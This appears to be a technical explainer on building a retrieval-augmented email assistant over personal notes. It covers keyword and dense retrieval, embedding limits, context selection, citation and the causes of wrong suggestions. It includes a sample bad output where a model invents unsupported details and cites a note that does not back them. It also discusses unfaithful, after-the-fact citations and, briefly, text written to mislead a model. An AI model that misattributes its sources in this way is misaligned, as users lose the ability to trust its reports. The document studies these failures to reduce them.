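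The example collection has 1.5 million tokens, so it belongs at the top of the table. It would need about 20,000 notes of the same average length to reach 10 million tokens. The collection is therefore small enough for an agent, but cost and delay are reasons not to use one, at least for suggestions that appear while someone is typing.

The poor result for dense retrieval is harder to generalize to personal notes. The embedding model was small, with 0.6 billion parameters, and each method could pass on only five chunks. With ten chunks and a sample of about 150 questions, dense retrieval scored 70.0 in the smallest collection and BM25 scored 83.0. The company's questions also contained precise names and terms, while the traps resembled the right documents in meaning, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this favours exact matching. When they reworded the questions, BM25 scored 63.9, still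 above dense retrieval at 51.8 but well below the agent at 73.3. They also ran each system only once per question. Someone's private notes may contain more nicknames and half-sentences than a company's records, or fewer misleading near-copies, and either difference could change how the methods rank.

The most useful result for a personal assistant may come from an agent that searches with BM25 instead of browsing files. On 150 questions, it scored 90.1 in the smallest collection, compared with 87.1 for the file-browsing agent and 81.3 for BM25 alone. In the largest, it scored 69.4, compared with 36.9 for the file-browsing agent and 54.8 for BM25 alone, and used about a ninth of the file-browsing agent's tokens. A reasonable design for the 3,000 notes is to run keyword and dense retrieval for every suggestion, fuse the results, and let a model search further only when they are inconclusive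 or when the user has asked a question and is willing to wait.

### Whether an embedding has enough dimensions

Dense retrieval also has a mathematical limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that an embedding's number of dimensions (how many numbers it contains) restricts which combinations of documents a search can return.

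Let n chunks and all possible queries have embeddings of length 1. A set S of k chunks is retrievable with margin γ if there is a query u_S that scores every chunk in S at least 2γ higher than every chunk outside it. If every possible set of k chunks is retrievable with this margin, then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chunks from n.

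For the proof, take two different sets S and T, a chunk i that is only in S, and a chunk j that is only in T. Call their embeddings vᵢ and vⱼ. The query for S must prefer i, and the query for T must prefer j:

u_S · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 2γ and u_T · (vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ 2γ

Adding the two gives (u_S − u_T) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and vᵢ − vⱼ has length at most 2, so u_S and u_T are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the C(n, k) queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so C(n, k) · γ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d. Dividing by γ^d gives the bound.

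This requirement is mild for a personal index. With 10,000 chunks, the top ten results and a margin of 0.1, the bound is 33 dimensions, and ordinary models have around a thousand. The bound is only a minimum, so 33 may not be enough. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that if any positive margin will do, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of chunks, which is 21 for the top ten. But when the margin is tiny, a slight change in the text can alter the results. The best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), or 0.16 for the top ten, and the dimensions needed to reach it grow only in proportion to k log n, so doubling the number of notes adds little.

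### Why trained models still fail

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, and models did far worse on it than we would expect from the bound. Each document lists things that an invented person likes, and each query asks who likes one particular thing. Each of the 1,000 queries has exactly two matching documents out of 50,000. All the matches come from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them.

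Embedding models with up to 4,096 dimensions struggled to get 20% of the needed documents into the top 100. When the collection contained only 46 documents, even the best model got less than 60% of the needed documents into the top two. Adjusting the embeddings directly, without using the text, showed that 12 dimensions were enough for those 46 documents, so the models had more than enough. Training one model on similar examples raised the share of needed documents in its top 10 from near zero to at most 2.8%.

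BM25 came close to a perfect score because the query and the document used the same word. When the researchers replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by nearly 90%, below most of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, answered every query correctly when it received all the queries and all 46 documents, in their original wording, in one prompt.

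Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the problem to the query embeddings. They left the document embeddings unchanged and calculated, for each test query, an embedding that would retrieve the needed documents. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these calculated embeddings gave a recall of at least 95%. Recall with the models' own query embeddings rarely exceeded 50% and was often below 25% when the search returned only as many results as there were needed documents. After training on LIMIT, one model had perfect recall on the training queries but only 6.8% on new ones. A late-interaction model reached 99.8% on the same new queries. Wikum and colleagues caution that their training method explains part of the gap, and many of the datasets were deliberately difficult.

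The size of a single embedding does limit retrieval on some tasks. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) constructed families of queries and documents that require single embeddings of exponential size, while several embeddings per text can handle them with far less space. Leading single-embedding models did poorly on a test built from these families, even after training.

In a personal collection, a note that lists forty facts about a contact is much like a LIMIT document. A search for who is allergic to nuts may miss it, and a model with longer embeddings is unlikely to fix this reliably. Splitting the note into smaller chunks, each with the person's name, should help, and so should keyword retrieval if the note contains the word "nuts".

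### Questions about the whole collection

A top-k search can miss relevant chunks even when its ranking is perfect, because recall at k can't exceed k/m when a question needs m chunks. Suppose the user asks, "How often did I meet Ana this year?", and 40 chunks each record a different meeting. A search that returns ten chunks can find at most ten of those meetings, a recall of 0.25. The model may then answer "ten times" and cite all ten correctly, with nothing in its context to show that 30 more exist.

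Increasing k helps only if the number of chunks needed is known in advance, and that number is usually what the user wants to find out. With k at 100, the results would also include plans to meet, cancelled meetings and several chunks about the same lunch. "Which of all my projects went over budget?" has the same difficulty, and so does any question whose answer might be "none". Finding the current workshop budget is partly the same problem, because the June figure is current only if no later note changes it.

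Wang and colleagues found that search often retrieves some of the needed information but not all of it. In their smallest collection, the top five BM25 results included at least one needed chunk for 94.7% of the answerable questions, but all the needed chunks for only 56.4%. On questions that required a complete set of facts, in a collection of 42,587 documents, the file-browsing agent scored 56 and BM25 scored 27. An agent can run several searches and keep a list, but its tools may cut the results short. For example, an agent that counted the files from a single search could never count more than 30.

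When the answer depends on stored fields, ordinary code is more reliable. A program can select every calendar entry from this year that lists Ana as a participant and count them, without ranking anything. If the answer depends on what the notes say, a model can read all 3,000 notes in separate calls and record each meeting it finds. The program can then merge duplicates and count the meetings. At 4 dollars per million tokens, one pass over the collection costs about 6 dollars plus the output, which is acceptable for a yearly review but far too much for a suggestion in an email.

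## Assembling the context and writing the suggestion

The program now has a ranked list of chunks and must choose which ones to put in the prompt, in what order, and with what surrounding text. Ordinary code makes most of these choices, and bad ones can waste good search results. If the June chunk ranks sixth and the program keeps only five, the model writes to Ana without it.

### How many passages to keep

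*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends retrieving 20 or more passages, reranking them and keeping the best three to five. Every extra passage adds cost and delay, and some will be distractors, which look relevant but don't contain the answer. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), which describes a system for regulatory compliance, adds that keeping more passages brings diminishing returns.

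A test from August 2026 measured how much distractors hurt current models. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, asked 270 questions, each about one long document, and added two or four other documents to the prompt. In one condition, these were on the same subject as the source but lacked the answer. In the other, they were about as long but came from the sets for other questions. If length alone were the problem, both kinds would do the same damage. With four added documents, the percentages of correct answers were:

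| Model | Source alone | Four unrelated documents added | Four similar documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Similar documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 5.6 points and unrelated ones by only 1.5, while Gemini's score barely changed. The effect is small and not very certain, since Luo and colleagues ran each condition once. The gap between similar and unrelated documents was clearest for gpt-5-mini, where it was significant when they pooled the results for two and four documents. These prompts were far longer than an email assistant needs. The source alone had a median length of 116,000 characters, roughly ten times the length of ten 250-token chunks.

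This favours keeping ten chunks rather than three for the budget reply. Last year's workshop budget is a typical distractor and may lower accuracy by a few points, but without the June chunk the model has almost no chance of giving the right figure. Ten chunks also did better than five in Wang and colleagues' comparison, with both keyword and dense retrieval, although on a smaller sample of questions.

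### Removing copies without removing evidence

Some of those ten places may go to copies. If the user pasted the March note into an email and three replies quoted it, the same sentence could fill five of them.

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested how duplicate documents affect answers, using invented events that no model could know from training. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, answered 72.6% of the questions correctly from one document, 72.1% from five copies of it and 71.6% from five paraphrases. It reached 87.8% with five documents of different kinds, such as a news report and a blog post, each sufficient to answer the question. Copies therefore mostly waste space, and they may do more harm when sources disagree. Ross and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schuster and colleagues in which repeating a single source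 swayed models as strongly as a real majority of sources, so five passages that give 4,000 could outweigh one that gives 6,500.

A program can find exact copies by comparing the text. For near-copies, the standard method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), from Carbonell and Goldstein's *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries* (1998). It picks chunks one at a time, always taking the chunk c with the highest value of

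λ · sim(c, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(c, s)

where q is the query and the maximum runs over the chunks s that it has already picked. The first term rewards relevance, and the second penalises similarity to an earlier pick. With λ = 1 the result is the ordinary ranking, and with λ = 0 the query no longer counts.

Two notes that contradict each other can look like near-copies. Suppose the June note had the same wording as the March note except for the budget figure. The March note has a similarity of 0.80 to the query and goes first. The June note has a similarity of 0.78 to the query but 0.95 to the March note. A chunk about the venue has a similarity of only 0.60 to the query and 0.40 to the March note. At λ = 0.7, the June note scores 0.7 · 0.78 − 0.3 · 0.95 = 0.26 and the venue chunk scores 0.7 · 0.60 − 0.3 · 0.40 = 0.30. The venue chunk goes in next, and if there is little room, the June note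 with the current budget may be left out.

Even without contradictions, MMR often worsens retrieval. In *Finding the Right Balance*, Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues (2026) used questions that each need two Wikipedia articles and measured the share of those articles that appeared among five results. Plain ranking scored 78.7, while MMR scored 72.8 at λ = 0.7 and 58.6 at λ = 0.5. When they filled the candidate lists with near-copies, half of them copies of the needed articles, plain ranking dropped to 52.6 and MMR reached 74.6. Copies that arose more naturally, from windows overlapping by 75%, made much less difference, with plain ranking scoring 75.0 and MMR 76.6. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* also reports that MMR consistently worsened rankings in collections on a specialised subject.

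Brouillette and colleagues propose diversifying the results only when the top ones contain fewer distinct documents, as estimated from their embeddings, than the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. One of their questions needed articles on the 1925 Birthday Honours and on George V, but plain ranking filled all five places with honours lists from different years. A search through weekly logs could easily fail in the same way. However, their rule requires someone to estimate how many pieces of evidence a question needs. For most suggestions, it is enough to remove exact copies and keep any passages that differ in a figure or a date. When several notes quote the same passage, the program should keep the oldest copy, because a later date would make an outdated figure such as 4,000 euros look current.

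### Restoring the surrounding text

The program can search small chunks and then give the model more of the note. If the index stores each chunk's position, the program can add the chunks before and after it, or the entire note, and merge any pieces that overlap. For example, the model then receives the line "We agreed on 6,500" with the discussion that led to it.

A note's original text is more dependable context than text written by a model. *CRAwLeR* found machine-written introductions that only paraphrased their chunk or missed its topic. Including whole notes is also cheap. They average 500 tokens, so ten come to 5,000 tokens, or 2 cents at the price of Claude Opus 5.5. For a diary that runs to hundreds of pages, the section around the chunk is a better unit.

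### Whole notes or the whole collection

Putting a few hundred whole notes in the prompt might work better than putting in ten. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on 162 questions about three industrial machines. It compared retrieving passages from the manuals with putting all three manuals in the prompt.

| | Retrieval by meaning | All manuals in the prompt |
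|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 73.1% |
| Average input tokens | 8,399 | 247,754 |
| Average cost per question | 0.45 cents | 11.8 cents |
| Median response time | 4.0 seconds | 2.8 seconds |

The full manuals succeeded in 52 cases where retrieval failed, but the reverse happened in 27, so having all the evidence in the prompt didn't ensure that the model used it. Average response times did not differ significantly. The scores probably understate both methods' performance a little, because the grader sometimes marked a model wrong for correctly replying that the manuals didn't contain the answer.

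*Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) found a smaller gap on calculations from credit-card agreements. Accuracy was 75.5% with the full agreement and 72.9% with eight retrieved chunks. Manual inspection traced the difference mainly to missing or incomplete excerpts. In both studies, the longer prompt helped because it included material the search had missed, so better retrieval could partly close the gap.

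The example collection is too large for a single prompt, and 248,000 tokens would cover only about 500 of the 3,000 notes, at a dollar per suggestion. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) points out that full-context prompting prepares nothing in advance that later queries can reuse, and that the computation for reading a prompt grows with the square of its length. (The price rises more slowly, because providers charge by the token.)

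A large context window also doesn't guarantee that a model will find what it needs in the text. According to *SCOUT* (2026), leading models are nearly perfect at finding one planted sentence in a long text, but they do worse when the relevant information is implicit, as in "We agreed on 6,500", or when they have to combine evidence from scattered places.

A sensible compromise is to retrieve by default and have the model read more only when that seems worth the money. Hamilton and colleagues suggest reserving the long prompt for questions that need several pieces of evidence or for cases where confidence in the retrieved passages is low. A user might also narrow the collection by hand, for example to one project folder. Google's NotebookLM lets users choose which sources to include, as Sood (2026) describes in *Google just made NotebookLM a lot more useful with its biggest upgrade*.

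### Does the order matter?

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models of the time used a passage best when it was at the start or end of the prompt. GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points of accuracy when the passage was in the middle. Many guides still treat this effect, known as "lost in the middle", as a major concern.

Position bias has mostly faded in large models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents and moved the one with the answer through five positions. In English, the best and worst positions differed by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4. For Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, the gap was 6.8 points in English and 9.8 in Spanish. Each position had 500 questions, so a gap of two points may be partly chance. The other 19 documents were selected at random, which makes the test easier than working from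 search results full of documents similar to the right one.

More training on long texts probably explains part of the improvement. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked one model during such training and found that the model's weakness shrank in the part of the text from about 30% to 80% of the way through.

When a model reasons at length before answering, a note's position in the context matters even less. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38% of them, the version without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents, a step the budget reply requires. However, reasoning takes extra seconds, which makes it hard to use for suggestions that appear while someone types.

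Some newer models are still more accurate when the relevant passage is in certain positions. *BERAG* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL on questions about images and found that it did much better when the right document was among the first four of 20. An assistant that runs a small model on the user's own laptop should therefore put the best passages first. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) argues that users can count only on a model's accuracy at the worst position, so a developer should test that as well as the average.

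With ten short passages and a large model, other considerations can decide the order. Chunks from the same note should stay in their original order, since a decision at the end of meeting minutes makes little sense before the discussion. Hamilton and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues in which retrieval that preserved document order could beat a full long prompt while using fewer tokens. Sorting the notes by date might help the model treat a June note as later than a March one, though none of these studies tested that.

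### One prompt instead of a sum

Order could not matter in the original system of Lewis and colleagues, because it processed each passage separately and added up the results. The version described earlier assumed that a single passage was behind the whole answer. Their second version let every token draw on a different one:

p(y | x) ≈ Πᵢ Σ p(z | x) · p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, the sum runs over the retrieved passages z, and the product runs over the tokens. Suppose the reply should be "6,500 euros, and the room holds 30". The budget is in the minutes and the room size is in an email. Neither text makes the whole reply likely, so the first version gives it a low probability. The second version can take the budget from the minutes and the room size from the email.

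Neither version can compare two notes. In each term of the sum, the model has one passage in front of it, so the term for the March note contains no trace of June. Today's usual practice replaces the sum with a single prompt containing all k passages:

p(y | x) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z₁, …, zₖ, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

With both notes in a single prompt, the model can compare their dates, but their order may now affect the suggestion. Tang and colleagues describe the single prompt as the default because it needs no change to the model. Some systems still run the passages separately and combine the probabilities, as *BERAG* did to make its scores independent of position. But this requires access to the model's token probabilities, and it prevents the model from comparing the notes' dates, which the budget reply depends on.

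### A complete prompt

Ross and colleagues presented passages as numbered blocks, a simple format that also lets the model cite them by number. Each block should include the title, author and date from the index. The prompt also needs today's date so that the model can determine whether a note from June is recent.

The instructions in *MUDDLE* cover two essentials: use only the documents, and reply "Not answerable" if they don't contain the answer. An assistant that drafts emails needs a few more. The prompt for Ana's reply might look like this, with three notes instead of ten to keep it short:

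```
Today is 14 September 2026.

Complete the user's draft reply. Write only the missing words.
Use only facts from the notes below.
After each fact, name the note that supports it: (note 1).
If notes disagree, compare their dates and use the latest decision.
If the notes do not settle the matter, write only: NO SUGGESTION

MESSAGE FROM ANA, 14 September 2026
How much can we spend on the venue and food for the workshop?

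DRAFT REPLY
Hi Ana, thanks! The budget for the workshop is

NOTE 1
Title: Workshop planning
Author: the user. Written: 9 March 2026
The budget for the workshop is 4,000 euros.

NOTE 2
Title: Minutes, June > Workshop with Ana
Author: the user. Written: 18 June 2026
Went through the quotes to settle the budget.
We agreed on 6,500.

NOTE 3
Title: Last year's workshop
Author: the user. Written: 2 May 2025
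The budget for the workshop was 5,200 euros.
```

A good output is "6,500 euros (note 2)." It continues the draft, uses the latest decision and cites the right note. The program can turn "(note 2)" into a link for the user and delete it before the email is sent.

A bad output is "4,000 euros, which covers the venue and food (note 1)." The figure is out of date, although the prompt contains the newer one. Note 1 also doesn't mention the venue or food. The model took those words from Ana's question and presented them as fact, and the citation makes the whole phrase look supported.

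If the draft had continued "and we have to spend it by", the only correct output would have been NO SUGGESTION, because no note gives a deadline. Models don't reliably produce this output, even when an instruction allows it.

The line about dates is there because a model may give a label less weight than a person would. Ross and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues in which models given conflicting passages relied mainly on relevance to the question and largely ignored signs of credibility such as the source. Newer models may do better, but an explicit rule adds only a few tokens. Style can also matter. In Ross and colleagues' own tests, small models answered 80% of questions correctly from a single encyclopedia-style document and 53% from a social media post, although a stronger model had been able to answer from either. Hasty private notes are probably more like the posts,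 which is another reason to include the surrounding text.

### Where citations come from

In the prompt above, the model writes the citations itself. It produces "(note 2)" by predicting the next token, like any other text, after it has already written the figure. Nothing in this process forces the cited note to be the one the figure came from.

Alternatively, a separate program can add citations afterwards by comparing the finished sentence with each passage and linking the most similar one, which may not be the one that supports the sentence. For example, "The budget for the workshop is 6,500 euros" has almost the same wording as the March note and very little in common with "We agreed on 6,500", so a comparison of embeddings could easily link the correct figure to the note that contradicts it.

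Even a citation that supports the claim may not show where the claim came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that recalls a drug interaction from training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The paper calls such a citation correct but unfaithful, because the model didn't use the cited passage. (An output supported by the passages is also called faithful, but it can still contain unfaithful citations.) Readers can't tell the difference from the text alone, because the model might write the same words either way. The researchers therefore altered activity inside Llama-3.1-8B to find the components that influence whether it cites. A developer who can only send prompts to a provider can't do this.

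Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often a model writes its answer first and then attaches a passage that looks close enough. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful in this way. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did this about as often as the model they started from, though one did it slightly more often. The experiments ran on free computing resources, which suggests fairly small models, so the rate may be different for the largest ones.

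Private notes may also be different. A model can't recall Ana's budget from training, so the figure almost has to come from the prompt. But the model can take the figure from one note and cite another, especially when several notes contain it. Ross and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment, CUE-R, in which duplicating a passage did not change the answers' accuracy but did change which evidence the model credited.

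This does no harm to the reply to Ana if the cited note supports the figure, but it causes trouble when the figure is wrong and the user tries to fix it. Suppose the suggestion gives 4,000 euros and cites the March note, but the model took the number from an old email that was also in the prompt. If the user corrects the March note, the next suggestion may still give 4,000 euros.

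## How a retrieval error becomes a wrong suggestion

A program can go wrong at any step between splitting the notes and writing the sentence, but the user sees only a wrong figure in a draft. To find out what needs fixing, it helps to separate the cases by whether the context was sufficient, meaning that it contained enough information to settle the question:

P(wrong) = P(sufficient) × P(wrong | sufficient) + P(insufficient) × P(wrong | insufficient)

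Suppose the context is sufficient 80% of the time. The model still writes something wrong in 5% of those cases, and in 40% of the cases where the context is insufficient. With these invented numbers,

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12

The assistant is wrong 12% of the time, and two thirds of its errors come from the 20% of cases in which the context is insufficient. Its error rate is therefore 40% in those cases and 5% in the rest. If a better search raises the share of cases with sufficient context to 90%, the overall error rate falls to 4.5% + 4% = 8.5%. If the search stays the same but the model declines to make a suggestion more often, so that its error rate with insufficient context drops from 40% to 15%, the overall error rate falls to 4% + 3% = 7%. A better search alone would have to provide sufficient context in about 94% of cases to match that.

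A better search is more useful to the user than holding back, because it can turn a wrong suggestion into a right one, while holding back only removes the wrong suggestion. Neither affects the 5%, which would remain even if the search were perfect.

Changing one of these numbers often changes the others. Retrieving more chunks makes the context sufficient more often, but it also brings in distractors, which can raise both error rates.

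### What counts as sufficient

The term comes from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which calls a context sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. Nobody has to know the right answer to apply this test. A context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Two undated notes, one giving the budget as 4,000 euros and the other as 6,500, are therefore insufficient, but adding their dates can make them sufficient.

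Under this definition, a context can be sufficient even if the plausible answer is false. A context that contains only the March note is sufficient, because 4,000 euros is a plausible budget for a workshop. The resulting error counts towards the 5%, even though the search caused it by missing the June note. A developer who finds many errors in cases with sufficient context should check for missing notes before attributing the errors to the model.

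Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts, then tested whether a language model could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with 93% of them. Checking whether the context contained the known right answer agreed with 81%, but a program can't run that check on a suggestion if nobody has recorded the right answer.

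Even a 7% error rate in the labels can distort the results. In the invented example, 18.6% of all cases would be correctly labelled insufficient, and another 5.6% would be sufficient cases mislabelled as insufficient. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors, the measured error rate with insufficient context would be 32% instead of the true 40%.

The same 115 pairs provide actual values for the formula. The last column below combines the other two, using the share of contexts that were sufficient (54.8%).

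| Model | Wrong with sufficient context | Wrong with insufficient context | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 26.1% |

Newer models have replaced all three, and each percentage in the first two columns is based on only 50 to 65 cases. Still, the table shows why the split is useful. Nearly all of Claude's errors occurred with insufficient context, so better retrieval or more abstention could have prevented most of them. Half of GPT-4o's errors occurred even though the context was sufficient.

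### The passage is missing and the model guesses

Adding context made the models in that study abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. GPT-4o's rate changed little, from 34% to 31%. Part of this drop is desirable, since a model that receives the right passage should answer. But as the table shows, the models also answered many questions for which the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident, though they didn't test this explanation.

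Guessing would produce more wrong answers with private notes than it did in their main tests. The leading models answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context, mostly because they had learned the answers in training, but also because some questions had only two possible answers. A private figure such as Ana's budget isn't in the training data and could have many values, so almost every guess is wrong when the context doesn't contain it. P(wrong | insufficient) is therefore roughly the share of these cases in which the model fails to abstain.

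Newer models seem to abstain more reliably when the prompt tells them to. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions for *LIT-RAGBench* about fictional companies, products and people, which no model could answer from training. They asked each question twice, once with the evidence among the retrieved chunks and once without it. GPT-5 abstained correctly in 93% of the English cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 97%. These figures include six questions with contradictory or broken evidence. However, Claude Sonnet 4 also abstained on 37% of the English questions it could have answered, compared with 9% for GPT-5. This isn't a replication of the earlier study, because it has no condition without any context, but it suggests that 40% is too pessimistic for a recent model with a clear instruction.

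Prompting a model to abstain works much less well when the context contains something that looks like an answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested three small models on questions with five passages each, telling them to abstain if the context lacked the necessary information. When no passage contained the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the time. Setiawan then replaced the answer in a correct passage with a wrong one and put that passage among four that didn't contain the answer. The models answered 41.6% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the wrong one. Asking the models to first reason about whether the context was sufficient only lowered the answer rate to 37.8%.

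The altered context is sufficient by the definition above, so a model that answers has followed the instruction. A rule about missing information can stop the assistant from inventing a budget when the search returns nothing useful, but not from copying a wrong budget out of a note.

An assistant that writes Ana a page has more gaps to fill by guessing than one that completes a sentence for her. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote autobiographical entries for 60 days of a real person's life. When it had no access to the person's records, every entry failed verification. When it was given retrieved excerpts and told to say when it didn't know, 50 of the 60 still failed. The raters found no entry that contradicted the records. The entries failed because they included details the raters couldn't find support for, though records the raters didn't see may have supported some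 of them.

### Only part of the evidence is found

Some suggestions need several notes. If one needs three, and the search finds each note 90% of the time independently of the others, it finds all three only about 73% of the time (0.9³). With the error rates from the invented example, the assistant would be wrong 14.5% of the time, compared with 8.5% for a suggestion that needs only one note.

Notes on the same subject are often found or missed together because they use the same words. Suppose a search finds each of three notes 90% of the time. It would find all three 90% of the time if it always found all or none, but 70% of the time if it never missed more than one. If the chance of finding each note were independent of the others, the search would have to find each one about 97% of the time to get all three 90% of the time.

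Suppose Ana asks how much the group can spend per person. One note gives the budget as 6,500 euros, another lists 30 participants, and a third records that 1,500 euros of the budget is reserved for the speaker's travel. The right answer is 5,000 / 30, or about 167 euros. If the search misses the third note, the model will probably divide 6,500 by 30 and write 217 euros. Both numbers it used are correct, and it can cite a note for each.

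Letting the model abstain is unlikely to help here, because nothing in the context indicates that a third note exists, whereas a missing budget would be obvious. A rater who sees only the two retrieved notes would probably also call them sufficient.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the missing information can be identified from the question. The question was about the financing of one company in 2019 and another in 2021. All the top chunks were about the first company, and the answer described only that one. A program could split the question in two and search for each company separately. It can do the same when Ana asks about the budget and the deadline in one sentence, but it can't split off a travel reserve that nobody mentioned.

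### A distractor is taken for the answer

A note saying that last year's workshop had a budget of 5,200 euros is true and on topic, but it answers a different question. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of distractor with 959 multiple-choice questions, each of which included "Insufficient information" as an option. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, for example, the distractor would give the wage a year later.

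They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any context. When the models received only the distractor, they switched to its wrong answer 29.3% of the time. When they also received the right passage, they did so only 0.9% of the time. Last year's budget is therefore most likely to mislead a model when the search has missed this year's. The rate may be higher for private notes, because a model that knows nothing about the workshop has no answer to fall back on.

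Asking the model first whether each passage applies to the question is not enough to prevent wrong answers. On a sample of 200 questions, the models recognised only 62.4% of the distractors as being about something else, even though every passage named its year, place or subject. When a distractor they had recognised was their only passage, they still chose its answer 20.3% of the time. Notes are often less explicit than these passages. A note headed "Workshop" may give its year only in the date field, so a program that leaves out the date makes the task harder.

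Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading individual passages are. They gave a model a question q and a passage p that didn't answer it, with an instruction to output NO-RESPONSE in such cases. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to do so:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model would output NO-RESPONSE with a probability of 0.1, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.9. The researchers called a passage hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if it scored below 0.2. They then added one such passage to a prompt that already contained the right one and averaged the results over both orders. These are three of the seven models they tested:

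| Model | Right passage alone | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 80.1% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% |

Across all seven, a hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 points. This is much more than the 0.9% in *MisleadQA*, probably because Amiraz and colleagues chose the passages that misled models most. *MisleadQA* also left out questions that a model got wrong with the right passage alone. An average distractor probably lowers accuracy by an amount closer to the figures in the weak column. Passages that distracted one model also tended to distract the others, so switching models may not help much.

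The researchers had a language model write some of the distractors. Of these, passages that gave a wrong answer and marked it as uncertain were the most misleading on average, and passages that were only on a related topic were the least. This is a concern for personal notes, which are full of guesses and plans. The note "Maybe 8,000 if the sponsor agrees" could do more harm to the reply to Ana than a note about the venue.

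The study also found that higher-ranked irrelevant passages were more distracting, and that adding a reranker made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting. Irrelevant passages that the reranker scores highly also tend to mislead the model that writes the answer. Reranking can still be worthwhile because it moves relevant passages up too. But if, for example, it raised sufficiency from 80% to 90% and also raised the error rate with insufficient context from 40% to 60%, the overall error rate would be 4.5% + 6% = 10.5% instead of the 8.5% calculated earlier, and more than half of the improvement would be lost.

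Short prompts offer some protection against hard distractors. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the share of hard distractors in prompts of different lengths, with easy distractors making up the remainder. In prompts of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B answered 89.0% of questions correctly with no hard distractors, 89.5% when they made up a tenth of the distractors, and 84.0% when they made up four fifths. In prompts of 128,000 tokens, the corresponding scores were 87.0%, 72.5% and 62.5%, so the first tenth lowered accuracy by 14.5 points and the increase from there to four fifths lowered it by another 10. Ten retrieved chunks of 250 tokens total 2,500 tokens, well below even the shorter length.

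Drops have been much larger with distractors written to mislead. For *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a misleading text for each question. On one set of questions that require several documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0%, while gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0% to 72.4%. On another set, Gemini lost less than two points. Ordinary notes are probably more like Luo and colleagues' distractors, which were real documents on the same subject, but an email from a stranger could contain text written to mislead.

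### Copying from someone else's record

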